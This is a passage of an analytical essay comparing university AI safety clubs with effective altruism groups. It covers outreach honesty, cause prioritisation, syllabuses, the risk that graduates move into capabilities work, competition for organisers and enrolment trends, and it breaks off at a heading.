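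At a workshop in August 2024, AI safety organisers voted on a list of claims. Nine agreed that advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risks, with only half a vote against, and only three wanted to discuss it. The resulting guide gave the claim its highest confidence grade but let clubs choose wording that ranged from "existential risks" to "risks from advanced AI".

The organisers were much less enthusiastic about a blunter version. Only three and a half agreed that a club should be as truthful as possible in its outreach, including sounding gloomy about the future, while eight disagreed and eight wanted to discuss it. Those who disagreed more likely objected to the gloom than to the honesty, since the claim combined the two and they couldn't vote on them separately. An organiser can write "extinction" on a poster and still see no need to say they think it will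 probably happen.

Current websites mostly follow the majority view. MIT's club called itself a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI", and its entry in the university's club list gives its mission as raising awareness of "potentially-existential risks". Harvard's mission page quotes the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts and public figures said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That statement probably explains much of the change, because a club is unlikely to look eccentric when it repeats what leading researchers have signed. Some clubs still put the milder phrase first. The headline on the Virginia group's home page refers only to "the risks of advanced AI", and visitors have to flip a card on the page to read about existential risks.

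This openness does not extend to EA. The 2024 poll included no claims about whether a club should name its funders or say that it began in an EA group. Organisers have concluded that students can handle the word "extinction", but they don't seem to have had a similar debate about whether to tell students about Coefficient Giving.

At the University of Buenos Aires, the founders at first put little emphasis on catastrophe. They advertised a course on AI's risks and its effects on society, and the readings introduced the heavier topics gradually. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research found that AI safety was much bigger than she had expected, and became a regular. The organisers told this as a happy story, and it evidently was for her. But anyone who felt tricked would have stopped coming, and the organisers might never have learned why.

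### Would the student feel misled?

A good test for any tie to EA is whether knowing about it would have changed something a student decided, such as joining, going on a retreat or applying for a job. This is more exact than asking whether a student who learned of the tie later would feel misled. The test works better with a student who has no strong opinion of EA. Someone who despises EA might feel misled on discovering that a facilitator once attended an EA dinner, while someone the club has fully persuaded may not mind any tie, as Columbia's former president didn't at first.

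By this test, a club doesn't have to say where its curriculum came from, because students judge readings by their content and can usually see who wrote them. An organiser's past in an EA group is also usually private. It becomes relevant if the organisers meet outside the club to decide which members to steer towards EA, because members would then misunderstand why someone had asked them to coffee.

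Funding falls in between. Most students wouldn't mind learning that a foundation concerned about AI risk had bought their dinner, since the funder has the same goal the club told them about. But the amount matters, because students don't expect a club to have a 24-hour office and a six-figure budget. A student deciding how far to trust the club's account of AI could reasonably want to know who funds the club. Since September 2026, a student who hopes to work for the Trump administration might also want to know before putting the club on a CV. MIT's About page passes the test on funding. Harvard's club has the same parent and funder, but its website doesn't quite pass, although one added sentence would fix it.

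Retreats need the most care because a student who has travelled for a weekend can't easily leave. An invitation that names the hosts, topics and guests is enough. If a club advertised a weekend on AI safety but spent half of it on how to choose a cause or where to donate, students would be right to complain, even if the sessions were interesting.

Mukobi's email passes the test on AI danger, which he stated about as strongly as possible. It comes closer to failing on EA, because the club had grown out of the EA network so recently. A student who only took the seminar probably wouldn't have cared about the EA ties, but one who became an organiser, took money from Open Philanthropy and only then learned how controversial the funder was might well have.

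A club can meet this standard with two or three sentences on its About page, such as "Some of our founders came from the university's EA group. Coefficient Giving, which also funds EA groups, pays most of our costs. You don't need to know or care about effective altruism to take part." This would put off very few students, because those who react to a name on a poster do so before they reach the About page, and those who read that far are usually interested already. A hostile reporter could quote this, but a reporter who looks up the grants will find the tie anyway, and has a better story if the club never mentioned it.

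The test is harder for EA groups to pass. If a student joins one to help the global poor and later learns that the organisers had hoped all along to interest people in AI, the student has misjudged what the group was trying to do. That is a stronger complaint than a student would have after joining an AI safety club and later learning that its founders were effective altruists.

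## What members learn about choosing between causes

EA groups try to teach cause prioritisation, which AI safety clubs don't attempt. Where the teaching works, a student who goes into AI safety has compared it with other causes first and can reconsider if the facts change. This is the main argument for keeping AI safety inside the EA group, but it depends on EA groups teaching the skill, which some of their former organisers dispute.

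### McCurdy's case

In June 2023, CEA's Jessica McCurdy wrote a companion piece to Jeyapragasan's *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*. It was for organisers who already thought AI might be the most important problem and wondered whether to switch from EA groups to AI safety groups. McCurdy was unsure and thought both kinds of group could be very valuable, but she stressed the reasons against switching because Jeyapragasan had argued for it.

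McCurdy thought EA groups had a decent record of finding people who think very carefully. An AI safety club wants such people as organisers, and can recruit them from an EA group on the same campus. She also thought good reasoning habits fit more naturally into an EA programme than an AI safety one. She found EA groups much better at this than most people but not superb, which made her more worried. If groups that include careful reasoning in their curriculum aren't superb at it, clubs that leave it out may do worse.

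McCurdy also wanted to keep options open. Effective altruists use the name "cause X" for a hugely important problem nobody has noticed yet, and a student who has learned only about AI is badly placed to spot one. Views about what AI safety most lacked were also changing quickly. She imagined that the strongest technical universities would have both clubs, with the EA group as a place where people working on AI could keep some ties in case they changed their minds. She admitted that many successful movements had concentrated on one problem without a general philosophy.

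Her evidence for the track record was thin. She noted that almost everyone at a summit of EA organisers had been influenced by an EA group, but people whom such groups had failed to influence were unlikely to be there. The argument about options is easier to check against events. Commenting on another essay that August, William MacAskill named three ways AI safety might stop being the obvious priority: progress in AI could slow, the problem could attract so much attention that it no longer lacked people, or the case for it could turn out to be wrong in important ways. AI progress has not slowed, but attention to the problem has grown enormously. Jeyapragasan had already called this the most important objection to putting more effort into AI safety groups, but admitted to not having thought through its implications. An EA group ought to ask every year whether AI safety still needs one more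 person more than animal welfare does, a question an AI safety club has little occasion to consider.

### Two courses, week by week

EA groups commonly base their fellowship on the EA Forum's *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook*. Fellows at Williams College meet in groups of four and follow the standard curriculum "more or less", according to the EA group's *Introductory Fellowship* page. CEA's online course, *Intro to effective altruism*, takes about two hours of preparation and a 90-minute discussion each week. The table compares the handbook with the spring 2026 syllabus of MAIA, the MIT club, which offers beginners an extra self-paced introduction to machine learning.

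| Week | EA handbook, with reading time | MIT AI safety course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why some ways of helping do far more good; seeking the truth instead of defending one's views (90 min) | How fast AI is improving; forecasts |
| 2 | Global poverty; estimating what an intervention achieves (130 min) | Systems that meet a stated goal but miss what people meant |
| 3 | Whether animals matter, and how much (67 min) | Systems that deceive, or learn a different goal in training |
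| 4 | Existential risk; human-made pandemics; expected value (49 min) | Ways AI could do great harm |
| 5 | Longtermism; forecasting (67 min) | Supervising a system one doesn't trust |
| 6 | Risks from AI (96 min) | Interpreting AI systems and testing them |
| 7 | The reader's doubts and the strongest counterarguments (105 min) | Law and policy |
| 8 | Applying the ideas to one's own life and career (51 min) | Research and careers |

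The handbook's readings take 655 minutes, or nearly 11 hours. A student who did all of them would spend about as much time on poverty and animals (30%) as on the three chapters about existential risk, longtermism and AI (32%). AI alone accounts for about 15%.

The handbook also teaches methods that work for any cause. Expected value, for example, is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it, which lets readers compare a certain, modest gain with an unlikely, enormous one. The seventh week, on objections, has the second-longest reading list. No week is devoted to ranking the causes. Each has its own chapter, leaving students to compare them in discussions and on their own.

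MIT's course has some of the same tools, since it begins with forecasting and spends a week on how exactly AI might cause a catastrophe. But neither it nor MAIA's later summer version has a week for objections. The readings at Toronto's student club are more technical still. The autumn 2025 syllabus, which TAISI (2025) describes as almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment course, goes from language models through training methods, supervision and interpretability to "technical governance approaches" in week seven. According to *AI safety university groups*, the Cambridge course that these syllabuses descend from had a separate topic on existential risk, but Toronto's week titles don't mention it.

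The EA handbook also concentrates on AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill suggested that perhaps 30% or more of the curriculum should cover other causes. He wanted EA to take on a wider set of the problems that a world with very advanced AI would raise. A student who works through the handbook learns to choose among causes that other people selected years ago, which is useful but isn't quite the open search that EA advertises.

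### What Columbia's president saw

A syllabus can't show how members end up choosing a cause. The former president of Columbia's EA group who felt duped after a retreat wrote in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that every highly engaged effective altruist they knew had settled on AI safety as the most pressing problem, whatever they had studied. The only exceptions had been committed to animals or trained in biology before they joined, and they went into animal welfare and biosecurity. If members were comparing problems, some of the biologists should have ended up in global health and some of the programmers in animal welfare.

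Choosing between causes is so hard that adopting other people's conclusions is forgivable, as the former president said. The problem was that the community treated making this choice for oneself as a virtue, while few members did it and even fewer would admit to relying on others.

The essay's most detailed example is a fellowship group that the president led. In the last week, each of the five participants named the problem they thought most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health, and two said AI safety, though neither of those two knew much about AI. The president thought the choice of AI safety was poorly founded but still urged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three.

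One commenter replied that two people out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, which seems right, since most of the group chose something else after eight weeks of what the essay parodies as a march towards AI. But the follow-up matters more than the vote. If only the two who chose AI had stayed, AI's share of the group would have risen from 40% to 100% without anyone changing their mind. Students who cared about poverty or animals might have wrongly concluded that EA had no place for them, and an outsider who met the remaining members would have thought the course had convinced them all.

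Other commenters defended the students. One argued that people don't need to study climate science before deciding that climate change matters most, and saw no reason to treat AI differently. A better test, this commenter thought, would be whether students could explain their reasons in their own words. Another said that undergraduates can't be expected to do original work on such questions, but they can read and judge other people's arguments, which is a way of comparing causes even though it can look much like deference. This second commenter had sat in on EA fellowships at Ivy League universities and had seen fairly sophisticated discussion.

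A more ambitious defence is that the dominance of AI might be correct. If the arguments for AI are much better than those for any other cause, a group that reasons well should mostly end up there, so agreement alone can't show that members have reasoned badly. The evidence against the groups is how they responded to disagreement, and some accounts in the thread supported the critic on this. A student who had helped restart an EA group at another university left because the others would not engage with criticism of AI safety. The student felt sure that pretending to be concerned about AI would have brought money from CEA. Someone else had met a newcomer who said they "should" believe AI was the top cause but, when pressed, cared most about mental health.

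McCurdy replied that CEA's staff had been tracking the problem for some time. They interviewed would-be organisers, put counterarguments to them, and looked for people who understood the arguments on both sides. One of the most common reasons CEA turned a group down was that its organisers agreed with EA's ideas without really understanding them. This screening must keep out some of the worst teaching. The rejections also suggest that agreement without understanding is common among the students most eager to run EA groups. McCurdy said CEA still let some of these students through, because students are there to learn.

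A member of CEA's courses team pointed out that the curriculum already included readings on undiscovered causes and a long list of candidates, and guessed that much of the trouble came from how people behaved towards one another, which new readings wouldn't fix. If so, the EA syllabus in the table lets groups teach cause prioritisation, but the facilitator decides whether they do. One good idea from commenters was for facilitators to have students imagine that effective altruism had arisen separately in 100 countries with no contact between them, and guess how often the movements would have chosen the same priorities. The former president suggested a writing fellowship in which members work out their own ranking of causes in writing.

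MacAskill made a different argument in his comment on the essay. He wrote that groups want to succeed, and that it is much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. His best guess was that AI safety, now large and well known, should have its own movement, so that EA could go back to asking how to do the most good without one answer crowding out the rest. On this view, separation makes cause prioritisation easier to teach, because nobody in the EA group is trying to meet a quota of AI researchers. MacAskill helped to found EA and was very worried about AI, so he had no obvious motive to play down either.

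A commenter who had come to AI safety through EA's principles objected that pushing such people out would go against everything the movement stood for, and thought it better to strengthen the teaching. The commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran intense workshops on clear thinking. Many of its staff were convinced that AI threatened humanity, but the commenter never heard them argue for this in a workshop. A group can evidently hold a strong view and keep it out of its teaching, though Columbia's example shows that 20-year-old volunteers find this hard.

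A student who wants to question the movement's priorities can, however, find plenty of help inside it, even if the fellowship didn't provide any. The essay is an example, since its author changed their mind about AI after rereading well-known criticisms of EA that effective altruists had written and discussed on their own forum. MacAskill and CEA then replied to the complaint publicly and at length.

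### Choosing within AI safety

Jeyapragasan answered the argument from reasoning by saying that AI safety demands the same skills. Members who accept that AI is dangerous still have to choose among theoretical work on alignment, experiments on current systems, policy, strategy, work on how AI companies govern themselves, and outreach. To choose well, they have to ask which would reduce the risk most, whether enough people already work on it, and whether they would be good at it. They also have to distinguish risks to humanity's survival from lesser harms, which soon leads them to ask what we owe future generations. Jeyapragasan had a low-confidence impression that the most involved students at the clubs asked how they could reduce the risk most, rather than simply looking for the most interesting puzzle.

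Comparing routes within AI safety teaches students about half of what EA tries to teach. Those routes all serve one goal, so a student can in principle compare them on one scale. Choosing between AI and factory farming requires deciding how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's life, and whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving one child for certain. An AI safety club has no reason to raise the first question and can easily avoid the second.

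The clubs don't always teach members how to choose between areas of AI safety either. Harvard's AISST tells applicants that its technical fellowship doesn't cover what alignment problems mean for governance, and it sends students interested in that to a separate policy fellowship. Students may take both, but many presumably pick one when they apply, before they have learned enough to compare the two. MIT's club gives law and policy one week of eight. Members still end up in varied places. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative lists destinations for 2025–26 that include the research programme MATS, the AI testing organisation METR, the state legislature and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

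Jeyapragasan conceded to McCurdy that, in Jeyapragasan's experience, AI safety groups had put less emphasis on truth-seeking, and that bringing it up there felt slightly unnatural. But the case for bringing it up was easy to make, because alignment is confusing and people seldom find out quickly whether they were right.

*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (2023) gives examples of how outreach can go wrong. An organiser might quote the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe without mentioning how widely experts disagree, or present it as inevitable that advanced systems will seek power, although the argument needs premises that some researchers reject. Participants might skim the readings and leave believing the conclusions. Someone with doubts might keep quiet because, in a safety club, the arguments for danger feel like the ones that are supposed to win. The post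 recommends reading in the meeting, asking a participant to summarise the argument before the discussion, inviting disagreement, and keeping in touch with machine learning researchers who aren't worried.

Some clubs have moved the reading into their meetings. MIT now sets no work outside meetings, British Columbia's course began each session with about an hour of silent reading, and Georgia Tech's organisers are thinking of going back to this because so many fellows came unprepared. Students who haven't read a paper have to rely on the facilitator's account of it. EA's online course still relies on two hours of preparation at home.

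The 2023 debate mostly overlooked another advantage of AI safety clubs. Harvard expects its technical fellows to already know the basics of machine learning, so they can check a reading's claims about how systems learn against what they know. The two Columbia participants who chose AI could not do this. McCurdy and Jeyapragasan may both have been right about the kind of error each had in mind, since knowledge of the subject protects people from bad arguments about AI and practice in comparing causes protects them from working on the wrong problem.

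Jeyapragasan also wanted leaders of AI safety groups to care deeply about reducing existential risk or improving the long-term future, because a group without such leaders was unlikely to set priorities well or keep a truth-seeking culture. In 2023 such leaders mostly came from EA, so Jeyapragasan's case for AI safety groups, like McCurdy's, partly relied on having EA groups alongside them.

### Why people work on AI risk

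Jeyapragasan also guessed that most people who work on AI risk aren't mainly moved by concern for everyone's welfare, and argued that, if so, a student doesn't need an EA education to join them. A commenter asked what does motivate them, apart from fear for themselves and their families.

Fear for one's own life is a weaker reason to work on AI safety than it looks. Suppose, to make up a figure, that one person's career lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. That improves the person's own odds of survival by about as much as driving one mile less. Someone who values all eight billion people alive today equally would count the same career as worth 80 lives, and far more if future generations matter too. Jeyapragasan suggested that people with little altruistic motivation might realise they had joined for a reason that doesn't hold up and move on to something else,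 and that strong ethical commitments might matter more for lasting career changes than amazement or alarm at what AI can do.

But people usually choose a career because they like the problems, admire their colleagues, or want to be where important things are happening, rather than by making such calculations. Those motives keep plenty of people in medicine and physics for life, but it's less clear whether they keep people in AI safety when a technology company offers twice the pay.

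British Columbia's club offers a little evidence. Josh, one of its founders, had hoped that good arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many students, because students put so little thought into their careers. As a facilitator, he didn't get the impression that this was happening, and participants' survey answers hardly changed. Lucy and Josh suggest several explanations in their retrospective. Paid jobs in AI safety are few and competitive, and the university has no famous alumni in the field for students to copy. Some students need the money or have families who expect a safer career. Others weren't convinced enough to study for months without pay, and the founders thought fully absorbing the arguments can take months or years.

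An EA group can't create jobs in Vancouver, but its members might have stronger conviction, since it attracts people who already want to organise their lives around doing good and gives them friends who do the same. No EA group appears to have published answers to a similar question from before and after its fellowship, so this advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

Many professionals have since used EA's reasoning to arrive at AI and then dropped the reasoning. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, Mjreard sums up their attitude as "They pointed us to the right problem – thanks; we'll take it from here." Students who join an AI safety club directly start out focused on AI, without that reasoning. That is fine if AI is the right problem and remains so, but McCurdy did not want everyone to assume this.

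### From a safety club to a capabilities job

The most serious criticism of AI safety clubs is that they may make the danger worse. A club might interest a talented student in advanced AI, help them learn machine learning and introduce them to people at the leading companies. Because safety jobs are scarce and capabilities jobs are plentiful and well paid, the student might then end up building the systems the club warned about. Organisers knew of this risk by 2022, when *AI safety university groups* warned that badly run programmes could increase interest in speeding up artificial general intelligence.

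Safety research can speed up AI capabilities. Students at MIT and Toronto study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get systems to do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Jeyapragasan thought that past writing and field-building on alignment had significantly sped up AI capabilities, possibly by more than it had helped alignment.

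A commenter asked how many capabilities researchers the clubs were producing for each safety researcher. Jeyapragasan guessed that the clubs led to about one median capabilities contribution for every 20 median safety contributions, with a range from one per 10 to one per 50, but added, "I don't really trust my numbers though." The guess covered only the difference that clubs make, so a computer science student who would have joined an AI company anyway didn't count against them. Jeyapragasan thought that so many students were excited about AI by 2023 that clubs added little to the excitement. McCurdy agreed that market forces mattered far more than student groups, though she was less sure that this held for artificial general intelligence.

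Other commenters thought the guess was too optimistic. One said they would be surprised if capabilities work made up as little as 5% of the total, or even 10%, and noted that the effects would take years to appear. Some knew graduates who had taken capabilities jobs, and another had heard participants in the programme now called MATS joke that they would have to work on capabilities if they couldn't find a safety job. Even a good ratio might worsen over time, as people who start out worried about AI move into building it.

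Jeyapragasan guessed that clubs would do good on balance even if they produced more than ten median capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so one more capabilities researcher changes little. Another commenter estimated that the whole field has roughly 20 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. If there were 2,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, for example, ten recruits to each group would enlarge the first by 0.5% and the second by 10%.

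This argument depends largely on using the median. A few exceptional researchers can matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones, and MIT's club had attracted winners of international science competitions. If one of them made an important breakthrough at an AI company, the averages would not be very reassuring.

Better figures have appeared since, but for a different group of people. In the summer of 2025, Christopher Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine selective fellowships in AI safety and governance, including MATS. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. In reply to a commenter, Clay estimated that around 30 people (4.5%) worked outside the safety teams at the companies building the most advanced AI.

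If those two groups don't overlap, the figures imply one person at a leading company outside its safety teams for about every 17 people in AI safety. That is close to Jeyapragasan's guess of one to 20, but the match is partly luck. Clay counted people, not the difference a programme made to them, and some of the 30 may work in policy or operations. If the remaining 15% or so, whose work is unknown, all worked on capabilities at other companies, the ratio would be about one to four.

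Clay called the 80% figure a rough indication. AI tools extracted the data, Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and several readers were surprised that the share was so high. People who leave a field may also be less likely to list its fellowships on their profiles. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported a similar share, with 78% of the 72 alumni who responded to a 2024 survey doing alignment or control research. Only 46% of the alumni answered, though, and if everyone who didn't answer had left the field, the true share would be about 36%.

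Neither source covers student clubs. The data include people who won a place on MATS, for whom the safety route has worked, but not the people such programmes turn down, whom the commenters were worried about. Georgia Tech's list of destinations is similarly limited to members who found AI safety roles. It includes a fellowship at Anthropic and a job on Meta's alignment team, which some critics of the AI companies would count as harmful.

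An EA education may not prevent any of this. A commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* complained that effective altruists can work on capabilities at a prestigious company and still get credit from the community for doing the most important kind of good. Jeyapragasan suspected that EA groups create more new interest in AI than AI safety clubs do. A computer science student who joins an AI safety club was probably heading for the industry already, whereas an EA fellowship might persuade a biology student to retrain in machine learning. If that student can't find a safety job, they may end up at an AI company that would otherwise never have hired them.

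## What happens to the EA group

An EA group can teach students to compare causes only if it has enough members and they disagree about which cause matters most. Students who came for global health or animal welfare may stop coming if AI safety stays in the group, but a separate AI safety club may draw away the best organisers.

### When AI takes over the group

Malaria charities and animal advocacy existed long before effective altruism, but AI safety developed largely within the movement. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Tom Barnes (2023) proposed that the two should now become more separate, with AI safety expanding among machine learning researchers and EA expanding in its other causes and as a general movement for asking how to do the most good. Barnes was very uncertain about this, but hoped EA could eventually have the same loose relationship with AI safety that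 it has with global health.

On a campus, this would mean an AI safety club that recruits from the computer science department and an EA group that introduces students to every cause, then lets them go. One commenter on Barnes's post likened EA to a university, whose students learn what they need and leave while new ones arrive. On this view, an EA group hasn't failed if a member leaves it for the AI safety club.

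Another commenter feared that if AI safety kept growing inside EA, people in global health would leave first, because they have so many other places to go. Effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health. The commenter had met people at EA conferences who worked on global health and were no longer sure they belonged there. Someone else had asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth attending for a person interested only in global health. The organisers estimated that 10% of attendees, perhaps 100 to 150 people, would work on it. The person who asked thought that was enough, but would have had doubts at half that number.

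Student groups are much smaller. If 10% of a group of 30 care mainly about global health, that is three people, and after one graduation a first-year student may have nobody to talk to about it.

A third commenter described how the imbalance reinforces itself. A newcomer who sees mostly AI posts on the EA Forum concludes that EA is about AI, and leaves or never joins. People who need a job move towards AI because the funding is there, whether or not the arguments have convinced them. Organisers who think funders want people to switch to AI careers look for students likely to do so, who are mostly men in technical subjects.

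Funders have a practical reason to favour students who care about AI risk. Commenters on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* explained that a donor who cares about malaria can pay people outside EA to hand out bed nets, but a donor who cares about AI risk needs people who understand the problem well enough to work out what to do. Student groups supply people, so they look more valuable to the donor who cares about AI risk. One commenter warned that a community could fill up with people worried about extinction because recruiters wanted them, even if extinction was the wrong priority. Another suggested that groups could encourage students who care about poverty to earn a lot and give it away, since global health needs money more than people. The donations would have to exceed the cost of the group, which is easier when undergraduates run it for a few hours a week.

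All this rests on individual impressions. A commenter on Barnes's post suggested checking whether people in global health were attending fewer EA conferences or were less likely to return, but nobody in the discussion had the figures.

The EA group would also lose some conversations if AI safety had its own group. One commenter was writing an essay on what advanced AI would mean for animals, a question that neither an AI safety club nor an animal welfare society would be likely to raise. But under the current arrangement, some people who would come for AI don't know that EA events cover it. At an EA conference in London in 2023, another commenter met someone who had completed an AI safety fellowship but hadn't realised that the conference would cover the subject.

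### The competition for organisers

Few students want to run either kind of club. When CEA began giving extra help to EA groups at ten leading universities in 2024, the programme had 15 organisers, an average of 1.5 per group. In August 2026, Hazem was looking for students to revive the AI safety group at the University of Pennsylvania (Hazem, 2026, *Help re-start AI safety at UPenn*). Hazem had also failed to find people to start EA groups at any of four nearby colleges.

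A new AI safety club therefore often needs someone who might have run the EA group. In 2023, McCurdy advised organisers in this position to choose whichever job they would do excellently. An AI safety organiser needs to know the technical subject or be excited to learn it, and it helps to be absorbed by machine learning problems for their own sake, since many members will be. Professors are also more likely to take an interest in an AI safety club than in an EA group, so its organisers need to be credible to professors. Many good EA organisers would be mediocre at this job, and McCurdy thought an excellent EA group might produce more AI safety researchers than a mediocre AI safety group.

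She also gave organisers reasons not to rule themselves out too quickly. People can develop enthusiasm, a club can concentrate on governance, and much of the work is collecting email addresses and making sure that things happen on time. If an EA organiser decides against starting an AI safety club, the EA group may still find a member who is better suited to starting one.

McCurdy's warning about crowding out came from EA's own history. Universities once had student groups for 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, and for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income, usually 10%, to effective charities. EA groups crowded out almost all of them. The parallel with AI safety is imperfect, because an EA group could absorb the work of both with sessions on careers and giving, whereas an AI safety club can't absorb the work of an EA group. If the club takes the EA group's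 organisers, nobody on campus is left to talk about global health or animal welfare.

Money is less of a problem than people, because funders now keep separate budgets for the two kinds of group. A Kairos grant to an AI safety club doesn't reduce what CEA can give the EA group at the same university, but the EA group still needs someone to apply for that money.

Organisers also have to replace themselves every year or two. In 2023 McCurdy pointed out that EA groups had already shown they could last, while the successful AI safety clubs were about a year old, well funded, at top universities, and run by unusually talented people. The clubs at Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech have since outlasted their founders, but Penn's needed restarting.

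AI safety clubs may find succession harder because of whom they attract. A former head of Oxford's AI safety group recalled taking the job because nobody else seemed willing. The group had succeeded in its aim of attracting technical students interested in research, so when it needed new leaders, it was full of clever people who thought research was more fun and more prestigious. The handover went well, but the former head attributed that to luck. EA groups have this problem too. In the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, someone who had spent much of college organising Northwestern's EA group doubted that the work had earned them any status, and suspected that a job at a prestigious trading firm would have earned them more.

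Some AI safety clubs get their organisers from EA groups. A marketing professional in Amsterdam took EA Netherlands' introductory course, became interested in AI, and within months had helped to revive an AI safety group there, which she now co-directs. Hazem thanked people met at EA conferences for encouraging the attempt at Penn. McCurdy's slides for a talk to potential organisers list former EA community builders who had gone on to other work, including Dewi Erwin of BlueDot Impact and Ryan Kidd of MATS, which both train people for AI safety. She chose successes to recruit people, so the list doesn't show how common this is. But if EA groups shrink, AI safety clubs may lose a source of leaders that would be hard to replace from among their own members.

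### A campus with two organisers

Suppose a university has two capable organisers, each with eight hours a week to spare. Running any club (booking rooms, sending emails, handling money, hosting socials) takes four hours a week. Each weekly discussion group of eight students takes another two hours to prepare and lead. Each organiser has an even chance of finding a capable successor before graduating. These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off the organisers face.

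| Arrangement | EA discussion groups | AI safety discussion groups | Chance that the EA group survives the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One EA group with an AI track | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| Two clubs, one organiser each | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| An AI safety club only | 0 | 6 | 0%, unless someone restarts it |

With two clubs, the organisers do the four hours of routine work twice, so they can teach 32 students instead of 48. Each club also closes if its only organiser doesn't find a successor, whereas an EA group with two organisers continues if either of them finds one.

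The figures assume that students fill every place. If technical students ignore the EA name and the AI track fills only one discussion group, the single EA group would reach 32 students, the same total as two clubs, unless the organisers can find more applicants for the EA course. Two clubs would then teach twice as many students about AI safety. If a new name makes that much difference, an organiser who cares mainly about AI will want a separate club, while one who cares mainly about having an EA group on campus in three years will not.

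The table also leaves out differences between the organisers. If one of them is a machine learning student who would find a session on charity evaluation boring, making that person co-run an EA group wastes most of the eight hours. With two organisers like this, the choice may be between an AI safety club and no group at all.

Separation reduces the number of discussion groups by much less when more people help. Four organisers could run 14 groups in one club or 12 across two clubs, a loss of one-seventh, compared with one-third for a smaller team. Outside help with the routine work would reduce the loss further, and Kairos plans to pay regional organisers who each look after several AI safety clubs.

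This fits McCurdy's idea that the strongest technical universities should have both clubs. She had in mind the five to 15 leading universities for AI. Their AI safety groups would have part-time or full-time staff to work with professors and graduate students and train people for research. The EA groups there would concentrate on students who care deeply about doing good rather than try to recruit as many people as possible. Elsewhere, CEA would keep helping students start EA groups. A campus with two organisers is usually one of these other universities, where an AI track is often the safer choice.

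The same trade-off exists at the national level. In *What do you believe is the ideal size for the Dutch EA community?*, an organiser considered whether to spend 15% of their working time in early 2024 on marketing, which could double sign-ups for the introductory EA course, or on setting up a Dutch initiative on existential risk.

### Whether EA groups have shrunk

The Netherlands has the most detailed figures, partly because one national organisation supports most of the groups. An organiser there estimated that 291 people finished introductory fellowships at university EA groups in 2022 and 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. Other organisers said students were far less interested in EA programmes than before and very interested in AI safety ones. The organiser who made the estimate later gave approximate totals for all introductory EA courses in the country, including online ones.

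| People who finished an introductory EA course | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, all courses | 45 | 402 | 298 | 190 | no figure |
| Netherlands, university groups | no figure | 291 | 212 | no figure | no figure |
| Netherlands, the national organisation's own course | no figure | no figure | no figure | 36 | 87 |
| Ten leading universities that CEA supports closely | no figure | no figure | no figure | 113 | 235 |
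| Other groups in CEA's support programme | no figure | no figure | no figure | about 650 | about 700 |

The Dutch decline started from an exceptional year. According to *Updates from the Dutch EA community*, the national organisation hired two full-time community builders in 2022, and the number of university groups rose from one to 13. Many of those groups were in their first year, when founders can still recruit their friends. Even in 2024, more than four times as many people finished a course as in 2021.

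Competition from AI safety clubs on campus can't account for the whole fall either. Subtracting the university figures from the totals leaves about 111 people who finished other EA courses in 2022 and about 86 in 2023, a fall of 23%, which is nearly as steep as the one at universities. FTX had collapsed between the two years, and an organiser elsewhere reported that another student club had pulled out of a joint event because its members had concerns about EA. Interest in AI was also rising everywhere, which could have drawn people away even if no organiser changed clubs. The number of Dutch people taking Giving What We Can's 10% pledge went from 40 in 2022 to 36 and then 56, so the people already involved don't seem to have become less committed.

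The national organisation, EA Netherlands, then grew its own course without dropping the EA name. It hired agencies to advertise, and by mid-2025 between 57% and 73% of applications came through Instagram, up from almost none early in 2024. Completions rose from 36 to 87. Many of these students were working professionals, so the result may not apply to universities, but it suggests that weak advertising explains part of the earlier decline.

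CEA's figures for student groups also rose. If its two sets of groups don't overlap, about 763 people finished introductory fellowships in 2024 and about 935 in 2025, a 23% increase. Over the same period, CEA's count of highly engaged members rose from about 236 to about 359. The number of people involved across all its programmes, including conferences and websites, grew by 20% to 25% after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024.

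Ten universities account for about 70% of the growth in EA fellowships. They include Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Oxford, which have some of the best-known AI safety clubs. The number of people finishing EA fellowships at these ten universities doubled, so a strong AI safety club doesn't necessarily weaken the EA group. *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), by CEA's Zachary Robinson and his chief of staff, reports that CEA revived several of the groups, including Stanford's. So some had been struggling, perhaps because of the AI safety clubs, and they recovered with help that most groups don't get. Between May and October 2024, CEA's small university team spent about a fifth of its time on these ten campuses.

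Yale is also one of the ten. If half of the 126 people in its 2026 fellowship finish, that one course will produce more than a quarter as many graduates as all ten groups did in 2025. Yale's organisers haven't published how many stay.

Almost nothing is known about groups without this support. An EA group that closes because its president started an AI safety club may stop answering emails, and CEA's totals can still rise if other groups grow. The figures also end before the political attacks of September 2026.

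### Where EA's leaders want groups to go

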